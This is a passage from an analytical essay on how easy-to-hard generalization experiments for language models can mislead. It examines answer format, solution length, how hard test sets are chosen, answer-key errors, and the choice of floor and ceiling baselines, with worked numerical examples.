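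The same effect can exaggerate differences between an easy arm and a hard arm. Suppose the easy arm gets 99.95% of tokens right and the hard arm 99.98%. On answers of 200 tokens, they succeed 90% and 96% of the time. On answers of 2,000 tokens, they succeed 37% and 67% of the time. The gap grows from 6 points to 30 even though each arm's per-token accuracy is unchanged.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still struggled at around eight. They conclude that output limits explain only part of the failure. Their method avoids the limit on a single response, but one wrong move can still ruin the whole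 attempt, so the failure could still come from small errors accumulating.

They also retested River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Both they and Lawsen point out that some of the original puzzles were impossible, because a boat for three can't take six or more pairs across. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Ranking these puzzles by solution length would have put some of the easiest in the hard split.

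### How much of the gain comes from format

Hase and colleagues tested whether their examples taught only the answer format. They had ChatGPT write 50 trivial multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 40 trivial yes-or-no questions for StrategyQA, enough for five prompts on each benchmark. The questions included which of cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread is usually yellow, and whether cheese comes from a plant. They gave these format-only prompts to Llama-2-70b and Mixtral, which then answered hard test questions without first reasoning step by step.

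Hase and colleagues conclude that the model learned more than the format, because scores depended on the difficulty of the examples even though every prompt showed the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best kind of prompt did significantly better than the others. On StrategyQA, hard examples didn't help Llama-2-70b, so seeing the format wasn't enough to improve its answers.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain came from format. That share is

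(format-only score − floor) / (easy arm − floor).

Suppose the floor is 40% and the easy arm scores 48%. Format provides one-eighth of the gain if the format-only prompt scores 41%, and seven-eighths if it scores 47%. Format alone is not enough in either case, so the size of the difference between the scores is what matters here, and a significance test only helps to show that they differ. Using the format-only score as the floor would make SGR measure what the examples add beyond format.

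The format-only prompts are also hard to interpret because their answers are correct. Under Hase and colleagues' theory, a true answer about cheese should bring out the model's representation of truth just as well as a true answer about physics. If these prompts had worked perfectly, the result would have been consistent with both explanations. Scores varied with difficulty, which counts against the simplest version of each.

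They did not run this control on GSM8K, where examples helped most. On problems of all difficulties, eight examples raised Llama-2-70b's score from 4.8% to 56.2%. The prompt without examples contained only a template with placeholders such as "[step one]", so the model had no worked example of how to lay out a solution or where to put the final answer. Format could easily account for a large part of the 51-point gain.

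In experiments with Qwen, Wu and colleagues attributed most of one model's improvement under reinforcement learning to format, which suggests that the effect of format can be this large.

Easy and hard examples can produce similar scores because both teach only the answer format. When Sun and colleagues put solved problems in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter Llemma, easy examples from PRM800K gave a score of 14.0% and hard ones 12.6%. With the better MetaMath solutions, easy examples gave 14.2% and hard ones 16.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the PRM800K examples taught only the format, which would explain why the hard ones gave no advantage.

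### How step scores depend on length

Length can also affect reward model scores through the way step scores are combined. A process reward model gives each step a probability, and for weighted voting, Sun and colleagues multiply these into one score for the solution. If every step gets 0.95, a 5-step solution scores 0.95⁵, or 0.77, while a 12-step solution scores 0.95¹², or 0.54, only because it has more steps.

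Voting only compares solutions to the same problem, so this matters only when right and wrong solutions to a problem differ in length. Suppose a correct solution has 12 steps that each score 0.95. A wrong solution takes a shortcut and has five steps, four of which score 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.75.

| Rule for combining step scores | Correct, 12 steps | Wrong, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.61 |
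| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The product is higher for the wrong solution even though the reward model identified the mistake. This can happen more easily on hard problems, since a correct solution may need many steps while a wrong one can skip them. But the bias against long solutions could also help on hard problems, if models tend to write long, rambling solutions when they can't find the answer. The reward model would then appear to judge hard solutions well partly because the product penalizes length.

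Sun and colleagues compared seven rules for combining step scores: the product, the minimum, the maximum, the average, two averages based on odds, and the last step's score. The product generally worked well for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-n selection, so they used those in their main experiments. The last step's score worked poorly for reward models trained on human step labels, but much better for those trained on automatic ones. These results justify using the product in practice, but they don't show whether it works because of the reward model's judgments or because wrong solutions tend to be longer.

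In one example, the reward model clearly did more than count steps. A level 5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and asks how far it goes in 90 seconds. The correct answer is 10 meters, but 139 solutions gave 36 and 99 gave 10. Weighted voting still chose 10, because its scores added up to 23.7 and those for 36 to 11.3. The reward model had given very low scores to a step that confused the units. But the correct solutions averaged only 0.24. Ten steps scoring about 0.87 each would multiply to about the same score, so a correct solution can score low even when each of its steps scores fairly high.

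Sun and colleagues also tested how well their 7-billion-parameter reward models could distinguish correct from incorrect steps and solutions, using balanced samples on which guessing would score 50%. The process reward model correctly judged 80.4% of individual steps but only 63.5% of whole solutions. An outcome reward model correctly judged 71.7% of whole solutions, and a model trained on both kinds of label reached 74.4%. Accuracy on steps is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy on solutions, though the drop between them isn't entirely due to the method of combining scores, because the two tests used different solutions.

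### When correct solutions have a recognizable style

A reward model can also get credit for recognizing who wrote a solution. In the mathematics section of RewardBench, a test of reward models, the model must choose between a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. *AceMath* (2024) explains that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. This may partly explain why accuracy on this section can exceed 95%.

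Kim and colleagues created RewardMATH in 2024 to make the test harder to pass this way. For each MATH-500 problem, the reward model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten. The correct one is GPT-4's rewrite of a human solution, and the nine incorrect ones come from other models' attempts. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that 14 models supplied the solutions. Most reward models chose correctly about 30% of the time or less.

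Some of this drop comes from having more solutions to choose from. If a reward model scores the correct solution above any given wrong one 95% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it will score the correct solution above all nine wrong ones about 63% of the time (0.95⁹). On the same assumption, a success rate of 30% corresponds to about 87% in each comparison, so the error rate per comparison rises from 5% to about 13%. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the fall from 95% to 30% suggests. The new wrong solutions may also be harder to detect for reasons other than style.

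A reward model trained on pairs like those in RewardBench could learn to treat concise solutions as correct. Its performance on hard problems might then depend on whether concise solutions happen to be correct there too. Sun and colleagues' training data, PRM800K, is less vulnerable to this because GPT-4 wrote both the right and the wrong steps, so the author's style doesn't reveal which are right.

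For their outcome reward models, Sun and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each training problem and kept the ratio of right to wrong ones between 1:3 and 3:1. Without this limit, easy problems would have mostly right solutions and harder problems mostly wrong ones, so the reward model could learn to give low scores to anything that looks like a hard problem.

### Controls for format and length

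The simplest control is to use the same answer format for easy and hard items and to tell the model which format to use in every condition, including the floor condition. On a multiple-choice test, this might mean asking for a single letter. Using one format removes differences in format but can change what the test measures. For example, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, which tests whether a model knows a method but no longer tests whether it can apply the method hundreds of times without a mistake.

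Experimenters can also choose easy and hard items whose reference solutions are about equally long. This would work well on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions and only a weak relationship between length and difficulty. On MATH, it would leave an unusual selection of hard problems with short solutions. On GSM8K, it is nearly impossible if difficulty means the number of steps, because matching on length would remove the difference in difficulty. Matching the training examples is easier. A prompt with 24 solution steps from easy problems and one with 24 from hard problems would contain different numbers of problems but similar amounts of reasoning.

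When there are too few items to match, a regression within one level of difficulty can use all of them. For the hard test items, the experimenter could fit

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + bH + cL + dHL,

where P is the chance of a correct answer, H is 1 for the hard arm and 0 for the easy arm, and L is the length of the reference solution minus the average length. Then b is the hard arm's advantage on an item of average length, and d is how much that advantage changes with length. If the hard arm is ahead by a similar amount at every length, length probably doesn't explain its advantage. If it is ahead only on long items, the easy arm may have learned to stop too soon or may have run into the output limit. It may also be worse at long chains of reasoning, so the experimenter would still need to read some of the failed answers.

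The regression should use the length of the reference solution, not that of the model's own answer. Training changes how much a model writes, so adjusting for the length of its answers could remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

A useful control for reward models is to score each solution using only its number of steps. The experimenter would replace every step score with 0.95, multiply the scores as before and repeat the weighted vote. Any improvement over majority voting would then come from length alone, and the experimenter should credit the easy-trained reward model only with improvement beyond that.

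## How the hard test set is chosen

Even when easy and hard items match in format and length, the experimenter has to decide which items count as hard, and the same trained models can pass or fail depending on that decision. Imagine a benchmark in which models find 80% of the questions that are hard for people easy, and the other 20% hard:

| Hard test set | Floor | Easy arm | Hard arm | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
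| Hard for people, easy for models | 70% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard for both | 10% | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| Everything that is hard for people | 58% | 72.8% | 76% | 82% |

With the same models and training, an experimenter would report an SGR of 82% on questions picked by school grade and 20% on the subset that models also tend to fail.

### Hard for people or hard for models

Hase and colleagues define hard data by people's ability to label it correctly, which is the definition that matters for oversight. They say labelling may be hard because the question needs specialised training or a lot of time, people are unsure of their answers, equally qualified people disagree, or the only reliable method is expensive, such as running an experiment. But their seven measures, which include grade level and question length, are stand-ins, and none directly records how long people took, how sure they were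 or how often they agreed.

This is a problem of validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. Two good measures of the same property should rank items in a similar order, but the correlations among the seven difficulty measures are fairly low. Hase and colleagues conclude that each measure captures a different aspect of difficulty and that experimenters should use several. Some of the measures may also be mostly noise. If question length is one of these, splitting by it would put many easy questions in the hard test set, and the SGR could be high for the same reason as in the table above. Every weak measure could inflate the SGR in this way, so a high SGR on all seven is weaker evidence of easy-to-hard generalization than it appears.

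A stricter test would use only questions that are hard by several measures. ARC has a grade, an expert rating and a cognitive skill level for each question, so an experimenter could keep only the 8th-grade questions that are also in the top category on the other two. The test set would be smaller, but a high SGR on it would be more convincing.

Human and model difficulty also differ outside school science. One college-level question in MMLU-Pro describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks for the enzyme's category. The answer, transferase, is easy for anyone who knows the vocabulary, and Kordi and colleagues found the question in the easiest of their ten bins. A postgraduate question about a method of depositing thin films was also in the easiest bin of its benchmark. But a question about which mutation would most affect an enzyme's binding site was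 in the hardest bin, although it is labeled "easy undergraduate".

The test set should contain only questions that are hard for people, because people can label the easy ones themselves. The most informative of these are also hard for the model, because it already answers most of the questions that are easy for it without supervision.

The best way to find such items is to test the kind of people who would supervise the model. The experimenter could give them each candidate question with a time limit, keep the ones they label wrongly or disagree about, and report SGR separately for items that are easy and hard for other models. The labeling costs money, but the test set needs only a few hundred or a few thousand items.

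Measures based on models also stop working when the problems are too hard for the models. Hase and colleagues left their model-based measure out of their comparison on GSM8K because the 7-billion-parameter models did extremely badly on it. Similarly, the Rasch model cannot tell which of two items is harder if every model failed both.

### Benchmarks that leave out the easy items

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human ratings poorly predict what is difficult for models. But some of their benchmarks contained only items already selected for being hard, which lowers correlations.

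Their data came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. According to its documentation, the leaderboard keeps only the level 5 problems from MATH, so even the "easiest" MATH bin comes from the hardest of the five levels.

Their 1,170 ARC questions also appear to come from a selected subset, since they label them as the Challenge set. According to LLM Stats' *ARC-C*, this set contains only questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong, one that looked up text and one that relied on which words tend to occur together. Hase and colleagues combined the Challenge set with the easier part of ARC, so the two studies seem to have used different tests under the same name.

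Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Suppose two measures of difficulty have a correlation of r over all items, and the selection reduces the spread (standard deviation) of one of them to a fraction u of what it was. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation among the selected items is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.29 when u is 0.4. If all the problems are at competition level 5, u is zero for competition level, and the correlation can't be measured.

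Human difficulty levels do predict model performance on the full MATH test, where Llemma's accuracy fell steeply from level 1 to level 5. Similarly, in Kordi and colleagues' experiments, the number of reasoning steps predicted IRT difficulty much better on the full GSM8K test set than on the level 5 MATH problems.

Range restriction can't explain all of the disagreement between people and models. The correlations are also weak on the Challenge set, which still has questions from 3rd to 8th grade, and on MMLU-Pro, which still has high-school and college questions.

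Because of the restriction, all of Kordi and colleagues' MATH problems would have been in the hard half of the split that Sun and colleagues used. Their MATH results therefore show transfer from some hard problems to others, which doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues. Fitting the IRT model to all five levels of MATH and both parts of ARC, then reporting the range of human ratings in each bin, would make the comparison fairer.

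### How hard the hard problems are

A "hard" problem may be hard only compared with the rest of its benchmark. *OMNI-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides a wider scale, with 4,428 competition problems ranging from introductory contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with a difficulty rating of up to 10. The ratings came from a website for competition mathematics, or from GPT-4o for competitions the website had not rated.

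They place GSM8K at about level 1 on this scale and MATH at about level 2, apparently by comparing how well models do on each. These are averages for whole benchmarks, so the problems MATH itself labels level 5 are probably somewhat higher on the scale. Even so, most of the range Sun and colleagues call easy-to-hard lies near the bottom of the scale.

Gao and colleagues' results also show how much depends on where an experimenter cuts the scale:

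| Difficulty level | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 42.9% | 55.6% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 38.9% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 27.2% | 58.0% |
| 7 | 16.0% | 28.3% | 47.0% |
| 9 | 13.8% | 22.5% | 45.4% |

The Qwen model's accuracy falls by 46 percentage points between levels 2 and 5, but by less than 5 points between levels 5 and 9. An experiment that trains on level 5 and tests on level 9 could therefore appear to show excellent transfer only because the test problems are barely harder for the model, even though they are much harder for humans.

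It isn't clear why accuracy levels off. Some of GPT-4o's ratings may be wrong. Gao and colleagues also left out problems that ask for a proof, because these are harder to grade. Much of the difficulty of an olympiad problem can be in proving the answer, which a model can skip if it only has to state the answer.

Reward models may also be less useful on harder problems. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, choosing among many solutions with a reward model helped more at levels 4 and 5 of MATH than at the lower levels. But in a similar test by Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 36.2% with one solution per problem, 36.3% when a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 8, and 36.0% when it chose the best of 256. Qwen could often produce a correct solution given more attempts. On a sample of 500 problems, its accuracy was 40.8% with one attempt, but at least one of 32 attempts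 was correct for 67.2% of the problems.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward model could not reliably recognize correct solutions to olympiad problems. Their experiment did not test easy-to-hard generalization, and it used best-of-n selection, which Sun and colleagues found less effective than weighted voting. Still, their suggestion is a reason not to assume that a reward model that works on level 5 MATH problems will work on much harder ones.

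They also tested GPT-4o on 500 problems of mixed difficulty, varying the difficulty of the solved examples in its prompt. Accuracy rose with example difficulty, except for a slight drop with the hardest group. This is some evidence that easy examples help less on harder benchmarks, though a test on only the hard problems would be more relevant.

Results are easier to compare when experimenters place both the training and test items on an outside scale like this one. Several test sets at increasing distances from the training items would be better than one, because they would show where transfer starts to fail.

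### How many problems a result rests on

Hard test sets are often small. Sun and colleagues tested their policies on 500 MATH problems. Their separate percentages for easy problems, hard problems and the whole test imply that 262 of the 500 were hard (levels 4 and 5), so readers can convert the percentages into numbers of problems.

| Training problems' solutions from | Policy | Hard problems solved (of 262) | Easy problems solved (of 238) | Whole test |
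|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 32 | 67 | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | After PPO with the easy-trained reward model | 39 | 108 | 29.4% |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | 39 | 105 | 28.8% |
| MetaMath | After PPO with the easy-trained reward model | 42 | 128 | 34.0% |

The rise from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard problems represents seven more problems solved, and the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% represents three more. The headline score of 34.0% covers all levels, and three-quarters of the problems solved were easy. Of the 26 extra problems that the MetaMath policy solved after reinforcement learning, 23 were easy.

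Whether a net gain of seven problems could be chance depends on how many problems changed in each direction. If reinforcement learning made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of a result at least as one-sided as seven gains and no losses, in either direction, would then be about 1.6%. For 15 gains and 8 losses, which is also a net gain of seven, it would be 21%, so researchers should report the number of gains and the number of losses.

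The original MATH test set has 2,538 problems at levels 4 and 5, but Sun and colleagues moved 4,000 of its 5,000 problems into their training set and tested on only 262 hard problems. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval around the 2.7-point gain is about ±5.9 points. With 2,538 hard problems it would be about ±1.9, narrow enough to distinguish a gain of this size from zero.

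Policy selection is another problem with such small gains. Sun and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during reinforcement learning and picked the one that did best on 500 validation problems from all five levels. That choice used answers to hard problems, so even the policies trained on easy problems received a little hard supervision. Using only easy validation problems would avoid this.

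The SGR figures in Hase and colleagues' study are also uncertain, because a ratio of two small differences can change a lot when a few answers change. The GSM8K figure, based on 333 hard problems, is 79%, with a 95% interval of ±60 percentage points. For StrategyQA, with 427 hard questions, the figure is 72% ± 93 points. That range includes both no transfer and perfect transfer, so the result is weak evidence for either. For ARC split by grade, with 1,588 hard questions, the figure is 96% ± 10 points, which is good evidence of strong transfer.

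### Choosing items the model has just failed

A convenient way to build a hard test set is to run the model once and keep the items it gets wrong. The model will then appear to improve when it is run again, even without training. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each item in one half of the original set and never solves any in the other half. On the first run, it fails 75% of all items on average, and a third of those failures are items it solves half the time. On a second run, it will solve one-sixth of the "hard" set on average.

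Choosing test items because the model failed them causes regression to the mean. The first score on these items is zero by construction, but some of the failures were due to chance. If the experimenter uses that zero as the baseline, every trained model's measured gain includes about 16.7 points that didn't come from training.

The false floor can greatly inflate the SGR because it adds the same number of points to the measured gains from easy and hard training. Suppose easy training adds 2 points and hard training adds 10, so the true SGR is 20%. If the false floor adds 16.7 points to each gain, the measured SGR is (16.7 + 2) / (16.7 + 10), or 70%.

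Having the model always give its most probable answer doesn't solve the problem. The model will give the same answer to the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt, such as adding examples, can change its answers to borderline questions. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random will get a quarter of its earlier failures right on a second try.

Requiring more failures reduces the bias. If the experimenter keeps only items that the model failed four times in a row, the expected score on a fifth try is 2.9%. A simpler solution is to measure the floor again in a new run after choosing the items. In the example, the new floor would be 16.7%, and the bias would cancel out of every comparison. Kordi and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by basing difficulty on the answers of thousands of models, so one model's bad luck barely affects which bin an item is in.

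### Wrong answers in the answer key

An item can also look hard because its official answer is wrong, which makes good models "fail" it consistently. Dataset cartography, a 2020 method from Swayamdipta and colleagues, estimates each item's difficulty by tracking a model during training. Kordi and colleagues note that the method also provides information about data quality.

Selecting the items a model fails as the hard set raises the proportion of items with wrong official answers. Suppose 3% of the official answers in a set of 1,000 items are wrong, and a model solves 80% of the items with correct ones. It will fail 194 of those and, if it never happens to match a wrong official answer, all 30 items with wrong answers. Items with wrong official answers then make up 13% of the items it failed.

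Kordi and colleagues checked their hardest bins by hand and found no sign of systematic errors. In the hardest GSM8K bin, they found five wrong labels, which is less than 4% of the bin and too few to explain why its problems are hard.

FrontierMath, a harder benchmark, had far more errors. It is a set of original mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts, that typically take a researcher several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains it, published a corrected version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the whole benchmark.

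Errors were about as common in the hardest problems as in the easier ones. According to a breakdown on systems-analysis.ru, which adds up to the same 42%, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). However, it removed seven problems from Tier 4 and only five from the 300 easier ones, so errors in the hardest problems may have been harder to fix.

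Random errors in the test answers mainly make an easy-to-hard comparison less precise. Suppose the floor, easy arm and hard arm would score 40%, 48% and 50% with a perfect answer key. If 20% of the official answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, the scores fall to 32%, 38.4% and 40%. Every gap shrinks by a fifth, so the SGR is still 80%. But the gap between the floor and the hard arm is now 8 points instead of 10, while the random variation is about the same, so the interval around the SGR becomes roughly a quarter wider.

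The FrontierMath correction seems to fit this pattern. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed broadly the same.

Systematic errors are a bigger problem than random ones. If the same people wrote the hard training answers and the hard test answers, they may have made the same mistake in both. A model trained on the hard answers can learn that mistake and get credit for it on the test, which raises the ceiling and makes easy supervision look worse than it is.

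Faulty grading can also distort difficulty ratings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that the leaderboard's mathematics evaluation was broken and that the company re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with a better grader. Difficulty ratings based on the old grades would be too high for problems whose correct answers the grader tended to reject.

Experts should check the whole hard test set before the experiment, or a random sample if the set is too large. Checking only the items that a model failed takes less work, but it misses errors that raised the model's score. After any correction, the experimenter should rescore the floor and both arms on the corrected set.

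### When a hard split stops being hard

A hard split also becomes easier as models improve. Sun and colleagues' starting policy solved 12.2% of their hard MATH problems, which left plenty of room for improvement. But in 2024, Gao and colleagues already cited a score of 94.8% on MATH for OpenAI's o1. If a model started with a score that high on the same 262 hard problems, supervision could add at most 14 correct answers, and a few mistakes in the answer key could account for several of those.

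The same has happened to the ARC Challenge set, where LLM Stats lists a score of 96.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Hugging Face changed the leaderboard for this reason, as the title of its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* suggests. The new version kept only the hardest MATH problems. Models soon solve most of the problems in even much harder benchmarks. Digital Applied reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which leaves about five of its 43 problems unsolved.

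Results from 2024 are still valid for the models tested. But if an experimenter repeats one of those studies with a 2026 model and the original split, both arms may score about the same because there is almost nothing left to learn, which could look like perfect transfer. IRT ratings can also go out of date, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of each item could change as models' abilities change.

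Experimenters should look up current scores before choosing a benchmark, then measure the floor and the ceiling for the model they plan to use. If the gap between them is no larger than the margin of error, they need harder items. They should choose those items by human ratings or by other models' failures. Choosing them by the same model's failures would bring back regression to the mean unless they measure the floor again.

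## Which baselines the easy-trained model is compared with

The floor and the ceiling aren't fixed properties of a model. The experimenter decides how much effort to put into prompting without labels and how much training to give the hard arm. Both decisions can change the SGR while the easy arm's score stays the same. Rewriting the formula shows how:

SGR = 1 − (ceiling − easy arm) / (ceiling − floor).

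The numerator is the number of points a developer loses by having easy labels instead of hard ones. A lower floor makes the denominator larger, so the same loss looks less important. Here are four sets of baselines for one easy-trained model:

| Floor | Easy arm | Ceiling | Points lost | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 28% | 4 | 83% |
| 18% | 24% | 28% | 4 | 60% |
| 5% | 24% | 40% | 16 | 54% |
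| 18% | 24% | 40% | 16 | 27% |

### Zero-shot prompts as the floor

The first row is close to Hase and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. Llama-2-70b solved 28.2% of the hard problems with hard examples in its prompt, and its score was about four percentage points lower with easy ones. Its zero-shot score was 4.8% on problems of all difficulties, so its zero-shot score on the hard ones was probably very low too.

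Llama-2-70b is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, so the low score may be partly due to the prompt. If a better prompt without examples had raised the score on the hard problems to 18%, the SGR would have been about 60% instead of 79%.

For the floor on StrategyQA, Hase and colleagues considered a step-by-step prompt but instead compared the probabilities of the two answers, which worked better. As a result, the model reasoned before answering in both arms but not when the floor was measured. On questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b scored 62.4% zero-shot, 70.0% with eight examples and no reasoning, and 72.9% with eight examples and reasoning. More than a quarter of the total gain therefore came from adding reasoning. If reasoning helps both arms equally, it raises the SGR in the same way as learning the answer format does.

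A fairer floor would use the best prompt the experimenter can find without worked examples, and allow as much reasoning as the two arms do. The experimenter can compare prompts on easy items, so that the choice doesn't depend on answers to hard items. This gives the floor a small amount of easy supervision, which makes the test slightly stricter.

### A floor that uses the model's own labels

A much stronger floor is possible without any human labels. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D with a high value of

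U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

For each example, the algorithm shows the model all the other labelled examples and takes the log probability the model gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the weight of P(D) relative to I(D).

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions and recalculates U. It keeps every change that raises U and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

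They tested ICM on judging solutions to GSM8K problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the better of two responses in Alpaca. The last column of this table applies the SGR formula to their scores, with ICM in place of the easy arm:

| Task | Zero-shot | ICM | Trained on benchmark or human labels | SGR of ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 96% |
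| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 116% |

A method with no human labels thus recovers about as much of the gap as easy labels did on ARC and MMLU in Hase and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is indirect, because the tasks differ and these test sets mix easy and hard items. But it shows that a high SGR over a zero-shot floor doesn't establish that the gain came from the easy labels. The model may have needed only some indication of what the task was.

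If ICM were the floor, easy labels could add almost nothing on the first two tasks. The remaining gap on GSM8K is 1.1 points, and each of the two scores is uncertain by at least half a point. Hase and colleagues couldn't have used this floor because their study predates ICM, but a new study could.

The room for improvement over ICM may also shrink as models get better. On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but about equally well with the 70-billion-parameter one. An experimenter who uses a strong model's zero-shot performance as the floor is therefore likely to credit easy labels with an improvement that the model could have made without them.

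Human labels still helped in some cases. When the researchers trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 pairs of responses, human labels gave better results on average than ICM. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. An easy-to-hard experiment would be most informative in these cases, because the model can't get the whole benefit by itself.

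ICM has one advantage over the usual easy arm because it works on unlabelled examples of the test task. If those include hard questions, the floor uses material that the easy arm doesn't. The experimenter could make the comparison fair by giving the easy arm the same unlabelled questions, for instance by running ICM on them with the easy labels fixed.

### Placebo training

Some of a model's improvement may not depend on correct labels, just as some patients improve on a placebo. Researchers can control for this by training a third copy of the model in the same way as the two arms, but with random labels or rewards. If they use its score as the floor, the SGR measures only what correct labels add.

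Some evidence suggests that models benefit from examples even when the labels are uninformative. Without initial examples, ICM performs close to chance because the model has too little context to infer the task. Eight randomly labeled examples are enough to start the search.

Random rewards can also help in reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* cites evidence that they raise the benchmark scores of Qwen models but not Llama models. Wu and colleagues also found gains from random rewards, but they traced much of one Qwen model's improvement to a chat format that had lowered its starting score. A researcher who uses only that starting score as the baseline will overestimate how much the model learned from the rewards.

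Suppose a Qwen model scores 50% on hard problems in its chat format and 70% with a better prompt. Training with random rewards brings it to 68%, training with rewards on easy problems to 72%, and training with rewards on hard problems to 74%. The easy-trained model is two points below the hard-trained one, but its SGR is 92% if the baseline is the chat-format score, 67% if it is the random-reward score, and 50% if it is the better-prompt score.

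Placebo training can also bias the comparison, because wrong labels can teach a model to give wrong answers. If the placebo-trained model scores below the zero-shot model, using its score as the baseline will make easy labels look better than they are. Experimenters should therefore report both scores and use the higher one as the baseline.

Researchers could also give every version of the model, including the floor, the same practice on an unrelated subject in the test's format, such as multiple-choice questions about law for a science test. But as with Hase and colleagues' format-only prompts, correct answers on any subject might produce part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

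### Ceilings that are too low

A hard arm with ten examples in its prompt, or 160 training examples, shows what a small number of hard labels can do. It may be far below what the model could achieve with thousands. Hase and colleagues' scores for examples and test questions of all difficulties suggest that their training didn't get the most out of the labels:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt | Linear probe, 160 examples | QLoRA, 160 examples |
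|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| MMLU science | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 75.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | not tested | 52.6% |

On three of the four benchmarks, training a model on 160 examples gave a lower score than putting ten or fewer in the same model's prompt. The score from training on hard examples therefore understates what the model can achieve on these benchmarks, which makes it a poor ceiling to compare the easy-trained model with.

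Hase and colleagues trained on so few examples because hard questions were scarce. But they also found that adding more examples to the prompt brought diminishing returns, as one would expect if examples only elicit knowledge the model already has. If hard labels can also teach a model something new, however, the model trained on hard data could keep improving after the one trained on easy data has levelled off.

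To help distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter could plot a learning curve by training both arms on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and checking whether the gap between them widens. Suppose the easy arm scores 48%, 50% and 51% while the hard arm scores 50%, 56% and 62%. With a floor of 40%, the SGR falls from 80% to 63% and then to 50%, so an experimenter who stopped at 100 examples would see only the 80%.

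#### Mislabelled hard examples

Mistakes in the hard training labels also lower the ceiling. In Hase and colleagues' simulation, easy labels became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Label errors can raise the SGR even when they make the easy-trained model worse. Suppose the floor is 40% and that, with perfect labels, the easy arm scores 48% and the hard arm 50%, so the SGR is 80%. If label errors lower the easy arm to 47% and the hard arm to 46%, the SGR rises to 7/6, or 117%.

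Whether to include label errors in the hard baseline depends on the question. A developer deciding which labels to buy should compare them as sold, errors included. A researcher measuring how well learning transfers from easy to hard problems needs a baseline trained on correct hard labels. If SGR exceeds 100% because the hard labels are noisy, that is a reason to buy easy labels, but it is not evidence of unusually good transfer.

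ICM's 116% on Alpaca may be an example. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four, so the "ceiling" model was trained on less reliable labels than it was tested on. In a more extreme case, the task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators got only 53.8% of the training pairs right. ICM reached 79.7% and training on correct labels reached 80.5%, so training on the annotators' labels would have set the ceiling far too low.

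The simulation varies how many labels are wrong but not which ones, which can also matter. The ICM researchers compared their algorithm's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the model did substantially better with the algorithm's labels. Experts' mistakes on hard questions probably aren't random either, because many experts may share a misconception. A model in the hard arm could learn such a misconception and apply it consistently, so the effect of random errors may be a poor guide to the effect of real ones.

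#### When more supervision gives a lower score

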